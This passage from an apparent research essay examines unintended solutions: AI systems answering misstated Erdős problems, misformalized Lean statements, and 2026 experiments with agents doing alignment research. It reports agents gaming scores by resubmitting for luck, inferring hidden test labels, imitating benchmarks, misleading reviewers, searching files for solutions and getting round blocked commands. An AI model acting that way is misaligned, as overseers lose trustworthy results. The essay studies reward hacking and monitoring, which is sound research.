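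Clymer suggests withholding everything published after 2020 and seeing whether the agents can make superhuman forecasts or discover the key results of the following years. This is a held-out test of whether they can find things their graders didn't know. Clymer acknowledges the plan's main weakness, which is that an agent that wanted human approval would behave like a truth-seeker as long as that earned good grades, and might stop on questions that nobody can check. The plan therefore works only if developers can already rule out serious misalignment of this kind.

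Yudkowsky had challenged Clymer in the comments on an earlier post, *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* He imagined a foundation that holds mistaken views about AI and runs an essay contest to find its own errors. Its judges keep giving the prize to whoever tells them there is even less to worry about than they thought. He asked how anyone could use these verdicts to train an AI that knows better than the judges.

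Clymer proposes training an agent on how people improve their opinions instead of on the opinions themselves. If the agent revises its views as reasonably as the most reasonable people would, and isn't faking its good behaviour, he expects it to reach about the same conclusions as people with much more time. Wentworth asked why good performance on questions people can check should carry over to questions they can't. Clymer thinks the main task is to detect and prevent faking, and that researchers can improve their methods by trial and error. Another commenter replied that researchers mostly wouldn't know whether training had removed the bad reasoning or only the signs of it. A poser who patches a problem statement has the same difficulty telling whether the patch removed a loophole or only the signs of it.

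### Observations that would favour each side

Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments on tasks that are easy for a specialist to judge and hard for anyone else. One could give non-specialists a mixture of good and bad solutions, let them use AI, and compare their verdicts with the specialists'. If the non-specialists rejected nearly all the bad solutions, including ones a strong solver had selected to get past them, Wentworth's argument would be much weaker. If they missed more bad solutions as the solvers became more capable, it would be stronger. Random planted errors, like Litvak's, are an easier test because nobody selected them for being hard to see.

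Clymer's held-out test would be most informative on questions that experts in 2020 mostly got wrong. If agents that learned from those experts' grades still reached the answers that later evidence supported, that would be good evidence for his view. If they repeated the experts' mistakes more persuasively, that would support Yudkowsky's view. Either result would be weaker evidence about conceptual questions that may never be settled, because the test uses questions that evidence eventually settled.

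A different experiment could test whether posers know their own purpose. Several people who share a purpose could judge the same solutions separately, then agree on exactly what each solution does and judge them again. Disagreements that disappeared in the second round would have come from missed facts, and more checking could prevent them. If the judges still disagreed about the model that omits a grim prognosis, they would have to decide what they meant by "misleading" before anyone could write a patch.

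## Mathematics problems that AI systems solved to the letter

Mathematics should be one of the easiest subjects for spotting unintended solutions, because mathematicians agree on what counts as a valid proof and can usually say what they meant to ask. AI systems have now attempted hundreds of written mathematics problems, so researchers can count how often a correct answer fails to address the intended question, and track how people then change the wording.

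Many of these problems come from Paul Erdős, who posed thousands of questions in papers and letters before he died in 1996. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Erdős sometimes worded his problems ambiguously, and Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. An AI system that takes a problem from the site therefore relies on Bloom's interpretation, which can't be checked with Erdős.

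### Fifty correct answers to the wrong question

In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini model, on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia checks its own work in ordinary language, and 212 of its answers passed that check. Mathematicians then graded those 212. They set aside 12 as ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended, and reached a verdict on the other 200.

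| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| correct, but not an answer to the intended problem | 50 | 25% |
| correct, and an answer to the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 63 correct answers, 50 solved a problem that Erdős had not meant to pose. The other 13 addressed the intended problem, but eight of those problems already had solutions in the literature, and three of the remaining five answers solved only part of the problem.

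The four-in-five figure depends heavily on how hard the intended problems were. If Aletheia had solved 200 of them instead of 13, the 50 unintended answers would have been only a fifth of the correct ones. Aletheia gave such answers to about one in 14 of all 700 problems. An alignment problem that nobody knows how to solve is probably more like the hard collection, where most of the successes came from flawed statements.

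Most of the misunderstandings arose because the researchers had not told Aletheia which definitions Bloom's site uses. "Convolution", for instance, is a way of combining two sequences. The sixth term of the result can come from pairs of positions that add up to 6 or from pairs that multiply to 6, and each definition is standard in a different part of mathematics. Aletheia often chose a valid reading that wasn't Erdős's. In other cases someone, sometimes Erdős himself, had copied the problem wrongly or left out a condition. Feng and colleagues don't give a count for each cause.

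The first kind of mistake is easy to prevent, since whoever poses the problem can provide the definitions. Omissions are harder to prevent because the problem statement itself is wrong, even when the solver has all of it.

### Erdős 75

One of the omissions, in Problem 75, went unnoticed in almost every check. The problem is about graphs, which are collections of points, some of them joined by lines. A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to give joined points different colours. Erdős asked whether an infinite graph could have chromatic number ℵ₁, the next infinite size after that of the whole numbers, and still have a very large independent set (a set of points with no lines between them) in every finite piece. More exactly, for every ε > 0, every piece with *n* points should contain an independent set of more than *n*^(1−ε) points once *n* is large enough.

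Aletheia answered yes. It used a theorem by Chris Lambie-Hanson that a graph can need ℵ₁ colours even if the number needed for its finite pieces grows arbitrarily slowly. Aletheia chose a graph in which a piece with *n* points needs at most log₂ log₂ *n* + 3 colours. Points of the same colour are never joined, so those of the most common colour form an independent set of at least *n* / (log₂ log₂ *n* + 3) points, which is more than *n*^(1−ε) for large enough *n*. A piece with a million points needs at most seven colours, so it contains an independent set of more than 140,000 points.

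Another of Google DeepMind's models solved a stronger version, in which the independent set must contain a fixed fraction of the piece. The model's graph has a point for every pair (*x*, *y*) from an ordered collection, with *x* before *y*, and a line joins (*x*, *y*) to (*y*, *z*). One can find an independent set in a finite piece by tossing a coin for each member of the collection that appears in it, then keeping the pairs whose first member came up heads and whose second came up tails. No two of these pairs are joined, because *y* would have to be both heads and tails. Each pair is kept with probability 1/4, so some outcome of the tosses keeps at least a quarter of them.

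The first proof was correct, and the second needed only one step repaired. Outside experts then noticed that the problem as posted was not Erdős's question. Bloom's site had copied the text accurately from a 1995 paper, but in that paper Erdős had left out a condition he stated elsewhere, that the graph must have only ℵ₁ points. Without that condition, a solver can use any number of points, and the construction with pairs starts from a collection larger than ℵ₁.

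Most of the 50 unintended answers were probably easier to catch than this one, because many were trivial. This one was a substantial argument, and the problem had been copied faithfully, so a reviewer who compared the problem with the cited 1995 paper would have found nothing wrong.

### Using provers to find bad statements

Formal statements leave less room for ambiguity. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes an open collection, started by Google DeepMind, of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, including 1,642 open conjectures. The computer can confirm that a proof proves the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what a mathematician had in mind. A formal statement that doesn't match the intended meaning is called a misformalization.

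The project finds many of these by attacking its own statements:

1. AI provers regularly try to prove or disprove statements across the whole collection.
2. People inspect the results, which mostly turn out to reveal misformalizations.
3. Contributors rewrite the faulty statement, and Bloom often clarifies the wording on his site as well.
4. The provers try again.

The project has an advantage over most posers because a prover can either prove or disprove a statement. The prover may find a short proof if a slip makes a conjecture too easy, or a short disproof if the slip makes it false. Contributors can therefore learn about both kinds of error, whereas the poser in the running example never heard from anyone with a good model that the ban on vagueness had excluded. Contributors are less likely to learn about a slip that leaves the statement about as hard as before, because the statement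 may remain unsettled.

By the time of the 2026 paper, contributors had fixed 291 misformalizations. The paper sorts them into three levels, depending on whether the fault came from the translation into Lean, details the informal text left unstated, or the informal text itself.

| Level | What went wrong | Repairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | misuse of Lean's syntax | 9 | 3.1% |
| Translation | overlooking how Lean defines something | 103 | 35.4% |
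| Translation | misstating the informal text | 140 | 48.1% |
| Underspecified | a convention that the source left unsaid | 23 | 7.9% |
| Source | an error that crept in as people repeated the problem | 15 | 5.2% |
| Source | a mistake in the original mathematics | 1 | 0.3% |

Translation errors account for 87% of the total, and many are slips that have little to do with the problem's purpose. For example, one definition required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd, including those beyond its highest power, but no polynomial qualified because those coefficients are all zero, which is even.

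The statement of Erdős 128 is underspecified. The conjecture is that a graph on *n* points must contain a triangle if every subgraph on at least half of its points has more than *n*²/50 lines. Erdős meant *induced* subgraphs, which keep every line between the chosen points. If solvers may also discard lines, they can discard all of them, so no graph meets the condition and the conjecture is vacuously true. The silent model also met its problem statement vacuously.

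The only mistake in the original mathematics was in Erdős 728. The problem is to find *a*, *b* and *n* such that *a*!*b*! divides *n*!(*a* + *b* − *n*)!, where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. Both *a* and *b* must be larger than a small fraction of *n*, and *a* + *b* must exceed *n* by more than a given multiple of log *n*. The original wording allows *a* = *b* = *n* for any large *n*, which makes both products *n*!*n*!, so the first trivially divides the second. The repaired version rules this out by also preventing *a* + *b* from exceeding *n* by more than a somewhat larger multiple of log *n*. An online forum had to settle the problem's intended meaning before AI solved it again. Two enthusiasts in their early twenties, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, obtained a solution with GPT-5.2 Pro, and Quanta Magazine reports that Price doesn't consider himself able to verify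 such solutions. Solvers like him depend on other people to tell them whether they have solved the right problem.

Sometimes a solver leaves a loophole unused. When Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, on the collection's version of Erdős 124, the formal statement included an unintended assumption, but Aristotle's proof didn't need it. However, the informal problem was also flawed, and Feng and colleagues describe the solution as a trivial consequence of known results.

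Contributors also try to catch errors before a prover does. Someone who adds a definition should also prove simple facts that ought to follow from it. For instance, the project's definition of the density of a set of numbers comes with a proof of the density of the even numbers. Such tests and other basic facts make up 36.4% of the collection, and contributors have proved about 98% of them. A test that a particular polynomial has only odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition. Similarly, the poser of an alignment problem can keep a list of solutions that each new wording should reject, beginning with the silent model, alongside the list of welcome results it should accept.

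Errors were common even in carefully reviewed statements, but few of them were loopholes. An audit of 100 statements from a 2026 release, which did not include open conjectures, found at least 14 that were unfaithful to their source. Seven of these were still valid problems and at least as hard as the originals, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. At most two of the weaker statements allowed a trivial shortcut.

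### Erdős 978 and its successive revisions

*Formal Conjectures* cites problem 978 as a case where repeated attempts to formalize a question improved the original. The problem is about which powers divide the values of polynomials with integer coefficients, such as *n*⁴ + 2. For a polynomial *f* of degree *k*, the open question is whether there are infinitely many *n* for which no (*k* − 2)th power greater than 1 divides *f*(*n*).

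The question grew out of work in Erdös's *Arithmetical Properties of Polynomials* (1953), which opens with the general conventions that a polynomial's coefficients have no common factor and that its leading coefficient is positive. Anyone who copies a single question from such a paper also has to copy the conventions that apply to it.

Open-access mathematical research insights' *Problem #978* reproduces an older wording from Bloom's site, which covers irreducible polynomials (those that don't factor) of degree *k* above 2, except when *k* is a power of two. This includes degree 3, where *k* − 2 is 1. A number is free of first powers only if nothing greater than 1 divides it, and *n*³ + 2 is always divisible by itself. The answer for degree 3 is therefore no, for a reason unrelated to what Erdős wanted to know. The same wording gives *n*⁴ + 2 as a particular case, even though its degree is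 a power of two.

An early Lean version on Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 978* page also allowed degree 3. It lacked the exclusion for powers of two but added the condition that no prime's (*k* − 1)th power divides every value of *f*.

A later version of Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 978* required the degree to be above 3, excluded powers of two and made the leading coefficient positive. It kept the condition about (*k* − 1)th powers, which is slightly too weak. Consider

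*f*(*n*) = *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4) + 8.

This polynomial is irreducible and has degree 5, so the question is whether its values are cube-free infinitely often. The product of five consecutive whole numbers is always divisible by 8, so every value of *f* is divisible by 2³ = 8 and none is cube-free. Yet *f* meets all the conditions, because *f*(0) is 8 and no fourth power of a prime divides 8. The page nevertheless listed the answer to the general question as "True".

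The latest wording, quoted in *Formal Conjectures*, applies the condition to (*k* − 2)th powers, which excludes the polynomial above. Each revision excluded something earlier ones had missed, and the exceptions became harder to see. Anyone who tries degree 3 will find the first fault, but the second takes some thought. This pattern is consistent with the faults running out, but the project chose this example because it was instructive, so it may not be typical.

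### Whether the repairs are running out

Better evidence would be the number of statements that needed a second or third repair, or a repair rate that falls over time. *Formal Conjectures* reports neither, but it does show that some statements were repaired more than once. After contributors restricted Erdős 128 to induced subgraphs, they had to correct how the statement referred to the set of points and compared sizes. Even a falling rate would be hard to interpret, because the collection keeps growing and newer provers find faults that older ones missed.

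A stronger prover found more faults in October 2026. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) describe in *h1* a simple program that lets a language model keep working on a Lean proof until a checker accepts it or the money runs out. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they tried 236 problems that the collection listed as open. They settled eight and also found faulty statements, several through short disproofs.

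One problem was a version of the Poincaré conjecture about smooth four-dimensional spaces. The formal statement omitted a standard requirement, called the Hausdorff condition, that any two points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. Without it, some spaces that violate the condition count as counterexamples, though they have no bearing on the real conjecture. The statement of Erdős problem 507, about the area of the smallest triangle formed by a set of points, allowed negative areas and counted triangles that used the same point more than once.

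Two of the eight successes were graph conjectures whose formal statements originally used the wrong quantity. One statement measured the graph instead of its complement, which has lines exactly where the original has none. Moalla and colleagues corrected both statements, and the model then proved them. In these cases, one round of patching was enough to reach the intended problem.

One loophole affects many statements at once. Some problems ask for a number, such as the largest possible size of a set, and the solver must fill it in and prove it is right. If any answer is allowed, the solver can write "the largest possible size of the set", and the proof is trivial. *Formal Conjectures* acknowledges that Lean can't check whether an answer is meaningful. Moalla and colleagues fixed the answers in advance where they could and dropped problems where doing so would have removed the mathematical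 question. This is a better patch than banning one phrase, because it stops the solver from restating the question in any words.

Experiments in which AI agents translated human proofs into Lean required a shorter series of repairs. Pegden (2026), in *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy*, reports that agents at first announced they had finished while parts of the proof were missing. Adding a separate checker solved this problem. Agents also proved theorems other than the intended ones, and in one case a single faulty definition among many changed the meaning of every main theorem. The remedy was to settle the target statements before the proofs began and have a person approve them.

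After that, weaker systems no longer produced false successes, but they sometimes made no progress. In one run, an agent spent about 150 rounds renaming an unproved assumption. Pegden then required every new step to add real detail, and had separate agents judge whether it did. Under these rules, a system proved all five target theorems of a new paper in about two days.

This series ended after three repairs. The last failure was relatively harmless because an agent that makes no progress wastes time but doesn't persuade anyone that the problem is solved.

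### Choosing the right question beforehand

Someone posing a problem can also try to pick a good statement before any solver sees it. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, including 50 with statements from the Formal Conjectures collection. Bloom selected the problems for their interest and difficulty. When a problem was ill-posed and could mean several questions, he picked the one that best captured its "spirit", usually the hardest. When the researchers had to make their own Lean statements with AI, he checked each one against the original.

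Across all attempts, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled five of the conjectures, and Adamczewski and Bloom treat all five as answers to the intended questions. They contrast their approach with an earlier run in which another Google DeepMind system attempted 353 formal statements of Erdős problems that nobody had selected for mathematical interest. That system settled nine statements from seven problems but unambiguously resolved only four of the problems.

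The difficulty in Problem 741 was the word "density", roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. For some sets this share never settles as one counts higher, so mathematicians also use upper and lower density, the highest and lowest values it keeps approaching. The earlier system disproved one part of the problem for exact density and proved it for upper density, but the version for lower density remained open.

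Five successes are too few to establish that careful selection prevents unintended solutions. Bloom also had unusual advantages. He had spent years on these problems, knew which questions other mathematicians cared about, and already understood the purpose of each problem when he wrote it down.

### The outside force in the Navier–Stokes problem

The same issue arose with the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed. The official problem statement, by Charles Fefferman, lists four alternatives, and a proof of any one is enough. Proving A or B means showing that the flow always stays smooth when no outside force acts on the fluid. Proving C or D means showing that some flow breaks down, and a smooth outside force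 is allowed.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a flow can break down under such a force. *Formal Conjectures* notes that this establishes alternatives C and D. OpenAI's computer-checked version used that collection's existing statement of the problem with only technical changes, so the company did not write the problem statement itself.

The official statement explicitly permits an outside force, so the force was not an oversight like the missing condition in Erdős 75. The proof gave an answer to anyone who wanted to know whether the equations can fail under a smooth force, but not to anyone who wanted to know whether a fluid can break down on its own. A and C don't contradict each other, since unforced flows could always stay smooth even if some forced flows break down, and a proof of either fact would have met the official terms. When a correct solution leaves part of the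 purpose unserved, the poser can sometimes keep the solution and pose the remaining part as a new problem.

### What carries over to alignment problems

Aletheia often lacked a definition or a condition, and it solved the problem it was given, apparently without trying to evade the intended question. People who pose problems can therefore expect some unintended solutions even from honest and competent solvers. Supplying the missing information fixes such cases, but it may do little when a solver knows the purpose and still takes the easiest route to acceptance. At least one mathematical model did look for such a route. Moalla and colleagues noticed their model searching the computer's files for stored solutions, and they had to tell it that there were none.

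The repairs are also easier in mathematics. For the 252 translation errors, contributors could compare the Lean statement with an informal text that was already correct. Only 16 repairs, about 5%, involved a fault in the source itself. People who write alignment problems will more often face that kind of fault, because they have no settled text to check against. Once someone notices that Erdős 128 needs the word "induced", adding it removes the fault completely, but no one knows of a word that would do the same for an alignment statement that relies on "misleading".

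When an AI system finds a three-line answer to a question that experts have studied for fifty years, mathematicians have good reason to suspect the question's wording. But an alignment problem may be only a month old, and a quick solution to it might just mean that the problem was easy. In mathematics, a computer can also do the remaining checking once people agree that the problem is stated correctly. In alignment, even after people agree on the statement, someone must still find out whether a proposed training method stops a model from misleading its users.

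## Experiments with AI agents doing alignment research

Unlike Aletheia, some agents working on alignment problems have exploited scores whose purpose they could explain. In 2026, Anthropic and the research organisation Arcadia Impact published several experiments in which agents tried to raise such scores. In some of them, the researchers changed the rules after seeing what the agents did.

### A weak model that teaches a stronger one

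In Anthropic's April experiment, Wen and colleagues asked agents how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The main data set consisted of pairs of chatbot replies, and the models had to predict which reply people preferred. The score, performance gap recovered (PGR), can be written as a formula:

PGR = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*),

where *w* is the weak teacher's accuracy, *s* is the accuracy of a student trained by the proposed method, and *c* is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels.

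The formula contains only accuracies and doesn't require the student to have learned from the teacher, although that was the reason for posing the problem. A method that gets the right answers from another source can also score 1.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best of these scored 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, a combined 800 hours. They chose their own experiments, shared findings on a forum and submitted results as often as they liked. Their best method scored 0.97, and the effort cost about $18,000.

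The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the people were tuning known methods and had much less working time. The agents also received a score after every submission, so they could select methods that happened to suit the test questions. Wen and colleagues concede that this turned their test set into a validation set, which is used to choose between methods rather than to judge the one chosen.

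A method that works only on one set of chatbot replies would not help supervise a more capable AI system, so the researchers applied two of the agents' best methods to mathematics and coding problems. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the top method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and that the coding score was still twice the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse.

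The score of 0.94 is good evidence that the top method's success was not just a quirk of the chat data. The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. The improvement was half a point, which is within the noise, and nobody could have predicted this from the scores on small models. The researchers suspect that their simple way of reading the model's preferences explains the weak result, and they tested only one method, so the agents' ideas may still work on large models.

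### Patches and submission limits

The agents also found ways to raise the score that had nothing to do with supervision. Some used patterns in the data that happened to predict the right answers. Others trained the same method many times with different random seeds, kept the luckiest result and built on it. Agents also worked out some of the hidden test labels from the scores they received, or obtained answers without using either the teacher or the student. The researchers had tried hard to make the problem difficult to exploit, but none of them predicted these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught using them.

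When Wen and colleagues patched the environment, the agents found new tricks, as the argument about the nearest unblocked strategy would suggest. But the researchers don't report how many patches they made or how often each trick appeared, so readers can't tell whether the loopholes were starting to run out.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects similar cases from coding tests. For instance, when the developers of the Qwen language models blocked certain actions on GitHub, their agents tried to get round the block with other commands. These cases show that agents sometimes look for a way round a patch, but they can't show how often, because patches that worked are less likely to get into a report on cheating.

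Wen and colleagues also considered limiting submissions. This suppressed the tricks only when the limit was about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully and the same tricks came back. A limit of ten also removes most of the feedback that makes agents good at scored problems. The researchers ultimately set no limit.

Choosing different data worked better. The agents had found so many shortcuts in the mathematics and coding data that the researchers kept those datasets for later tests and had the agents work on the chat data, which was harder to exploit. Whoever poses the problem can do this without anticipating every trick, provided a less exploitable version exists.

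For mathematics and coding, the researchers took the ordinary precaution of setting aside harder questions from a different source or difficulty level. This did not reveal the shortcuts, because methods that relied on patterns in the data did well on those questions too. If both sets of questions contain the same pattern, a method that uses it will do well on both. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new data sets.

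### Ten misbehaviours and several benchmarks

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes Anthropic's second experiment, from August. Each team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to train one misbehaviour out of a small language model. A team worked for up to 48 hours, and each method it tried was limited to about half an hour of training on one processor.

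The score was a geometric mean over several benchmarks, which penalised methods that did well on some benchmarks but poorly on others. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third has an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of 32%.

Before training anything, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method. AI monitors read the code, compared it with the paper, and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. The agent then submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, so it could not recover test labels by adjusting its answers.

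The researchers checked the results on a benchmark that the agents never saw, on models up to 4.7 times as large, and with Petri. Petri uses one AI model to invent difficult conversations meant to provoke misbehaviour and another to grade the replies. For all ten misbehaviours, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark. The methods also did better than the untrained models in almost all the Petri tests.

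For comparison, 28 safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the misbehaviours, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' methods outperformed the best human proposal after about six hours on average, although the researchers could not test or revise their ideas.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best recipe closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This result was more encouraging than the April trial on a production model. But the agent was optimising for the Petri score throughout, so the 65% does not come from a hidden test of whether the recipe served its intended purpose.

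Across the main runs, the agents proposed 1,601 methods, and the researchers flagged 39 (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, in 10 it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in 8 it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden step. These total 44 because some methods fit more than one category. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became the reported method for any misbehaviour.

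The true number could be higher, because AI models found these cases by reading the agents' actions and reasoning. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that they caught most of the cheating, since the agents' reasoning still tends to reveal it. Chen and colleagues add that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that more determined agents might evade it.

### Unintended solutions without cheating

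The 2.4% also leaves out methods that followed every rule but missed part of the purpose. The easiest way for a model to look safe is to refuse more requests, which makes it similar to the silent model. Chen and colleagues anticipated this in two week-long runs where agents had to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in larger models. They disqualified any submission that refused harmless requests measurably more than the untrained model did.

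On the smaller model, 69 of the 73 rejected submissions failed this condition, including the highest-scoring submission, which had 48 points. The best accepted submission scored 21.6.

The condition blocked the worst cases, but the accepted winner had moved up to the limit. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more needless refusals, the untrained model averaged 1.011 and the winner 1.047. The winner passed only because the lower end of its margin of error just touched the limit. The winner on the other model passed by 0.001.

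Something similar happened in the main runs, where a method had to leave the model's general abilities intact. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for half of them. All ten passed because the test was too small to reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. The agents may not have known how large a drop the test could miss. Any patch that depends on a noisy measurement will miss some violations, and selecting for a high score tends to push methods toward the limit of what it can detect.

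Above the middle of the leaderboard, higher scores also brought little further safety, though most of the extra optimisation did no harm. The researchers ran Petri tests on four methods from different parts of the leaderboard for each of two misbehaviours. On deception, where lower is better, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4, and the winner 5.7. On resisting instructions hidden in documents, the corresponding scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. With so few methods tested, this is only a hint that leaderboard scores can rise without similar gains in safety.

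### Why the two designs are hard to compare

The August experiment produced fewer reported tricks than the April experiment and better evidence that the methods work elsewhere, but the two experiments also differed in many other ways.

| | April | August |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | nine, running Claude Opus 4.6 | five per misbehaviour, running Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Score | one measure on one data set | geometric mean of several benchmarks, with a condition on general ability |
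| Submission | answers to test questions | a trained model |
| Review | researchers disqualified tricks they detected | AI monitors also approved each method's code beforehand |
| Later tests | new kinds of data and a production model | an unseen benchmark, simulated conversations and larger models |

Each of these changes could plausibly have helped, but Anthropic made them together while also changing the problem, so nobody can tell how much the geometric mean, the code review or the hidden tests each contributed to the outcome. Wen and colleagues also did not report a cheating rate to compare with the 2.4%.

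The number of benchmarks was the only factor that came close to being tested on its own. Chen and colleagues asked three teams to make a model refuse harmful requests despite tricks designed to get round its training, and scored each team on a different single benchmark. All three teams raised their scores, and the median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% or 79% of the gap, depending on the benchmark. When the researchers tried each team's winning method on three related, unseen benchmarks, the average change was close to zero.

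The main run on the same problem scored methods on several benchmarks at once, and the winning method did improve results on an unseen benchmark. The comparison is not perfectly controlled because the teams differed in size, and it measures how well methods transfer, not how often agents cheat. It is still the best evidence from either experiment that a broader problem statement produces solutions closer to the purpose. Chen and colleagues also found it hard to predict which single benchmark would transfer best, and recommend using as many as possible.

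### Noisy scores at Arcadia Impact

Arcadia's *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* looks more closely at individual agents. In each of its three case studies, four to six Claude agents compete on a leaderboard, typically for about 16 hours, and produce a couple of hundred submissions. To understand an agent's behaviour, the researchers copy its conversation partway through a run and ask the copy what its goal is and whether it would act differently without a competition.

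In one case, agents had to teach a model invented concepts, each a set of features such as a colour, an animal and a shape, so that the model could fill in missing features. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought all the agents had done useful work. But one agent had decided that the remaining differences in score were mostly noise, and made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row. When the researchers questioned the agent, it said that the final ranking used its highest score and that it would have stopped much earlier without the competition.

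Resubmitting the same work can raise its best score considerably. If repeated scores for the same text follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten will average about 1.5 points above the text's mean, and the best of a hundred about 2.5 points.

Another case had no objective measure. Agents had to collect evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions have spread through the AI safety community, and AI judges scored the drafts. The judges gave the same text 5.75 points once and 3.0 another time. The agents noticed this inconsistency and kept resubmitting the same text, so the post had barely changed after about 150 submissions.

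The researchers intervened three times:

1. They asked the agents in comments to try new things. The agents changed the wording slightly, saw no improvement and went back to resubmitting.
2. They changed how much each part of the score counted. The agents worked out the new weights, simulated part of the judging, concluded that the scores were still noisy and went back to resubmitting.
3. They supplied a draft that a human researcher was writing. The agents submitted it, saw that it scored poorly and went back to resubmitting.

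None of the interventions removed the loophole, so this is weaker evidence against patching than it looks. The scores were still noisy, and a lucky score still counted. The agents were also still under instruction to maximise the score, which conflicted with the researchers' requests for better science. A more relevant patch would be to rank each text by its average score, or to judge the finalists again with fresh scores, but nobody tried either in this run.

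The researchers repeated the task with a different Claude model, a longer run and no interventions, and the agents behaved in much the same way. The researchers suspect the task itself may have encouraged this behavior, because it fixed the blog post's conclusion in advance and agents may have inferred that misrepresenting evidence was acceptable. The repeat used the same task, so it cannot rule out this explanation.

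Resubmitting for luck is the only trick that appeared at both organisations, and it accounted for two-thirds of the flagged cases in Anthropic's August study. Because it doesn't depend on what the problem is about, whoever sets the problem can guard against it before the first submission.

The remaining case, which went best by accident, required agents to give a model a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on) and make it survive further training. Their methods reached the maximum score almost immediately, so the agents designed harder tests of their own and eventually found a method that passed them. The same thing happened in a second run with one fewer agent.

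Arcadia's researchers think the agents were free to pursue the task's purpose once they could no longer pursue its literal wording. That is plausible, and it supports the idea of giving solvers no extra reward above a threshold. But this purpose was also unusually easy to extend. Anyone who knows that a backdoor should survive retraining can try more severe retraining, whereas a blog post has no equally obvious harder test.

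### Telling agents the purpose

Telling an agent what a score is for does not always stop the agent from exploiting it. One commenter on Arcadia's post described a personal project in which they asked Claude to write a program that redraws images using polygons. Claude could submit 20 versions for scoring on a set of hidden images. The instructions said that those scores were only a proxy, and that the true goal was to do well on another set of images, for which Claude would never get feedback. Claude still used its last 13 submissions to run the same algorithm with different random numbers, looking for a better proxy score.

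That was one run on a problem unrelated to alignment. METR did a more systematic test in 2025, and Rogero reproduces the results. With the original instructions, a model cheated in 80% of attempts. When METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, it cheated in 95%. Asking "Please do not cheat" made no difference. The rate fell to 70% when METR asked the model not to "reward hack", the technical term for exploiting a score, and also when METR explained that researchers would use the code in work on Alzheimer's disease.

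Every figure is a multiple of 5%, so there may have been as few as 20 attempts per prompt, and the increase to 95% could easily be chance. The models are also more than a year old. But if any of these instructions had worked reliably, even a small test should have shown a much larger drop.

Chen and colleagues gave their agents better instructions than most. The briefing defined the misbehaviour, explained what each benchmark measured, and warned that simple tricks such as always refusing would not raise the score. Few of the agents cheated, but they also worked under code review, and the researchers did not try the same set-up with a less informative briefing, so it is unclear how much the briefing helped.

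The Arcadia agent that farmed noise understood the task and gave the leaderboard as its reason. Changing what earns a high score is likely to affect such an agent more than adding another paragraph of explanation.

### Patched and unpatched checkers compared

Neither Anthropic nor Arcadia gave agents the same alignment problem with and without a series of patches. Other researchers have made that comparison for coding tasks, where an automatic checker judges whether an agent has succeeded. In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a single round of precautions, including protecting the checker better and restricting access to files, cut the exploitation rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. Agents completed about as many tasks as before.

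*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) automates the cycle of attack and repair to find out what happens over many rounds. One AI agent tries to pass the checker without doing the task, and another patches the checker. A patch stays only if legitimate work still passes. The researchers then test the patched checker with stronger models that took no part in the patching and are told to cheat.

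The first test used tasks that ask for fast programs for graphics chips and all share one checker. Before patching, one of the stronger models succeeded in 62% of attacks based on publicly known tricks and 76% of attacks it devised itself. After eight rounds of patching, both rates were zero, and they stayed there. The attacker inside the loop, which could read the checker's code, was still finding new tricks when the run ended after 14 rounds. Loopholes remained, but outside attackers no longer found them. This is the favourable case in the mathematical model, where the remaining loopholes are so obscure that few ever need a patch.

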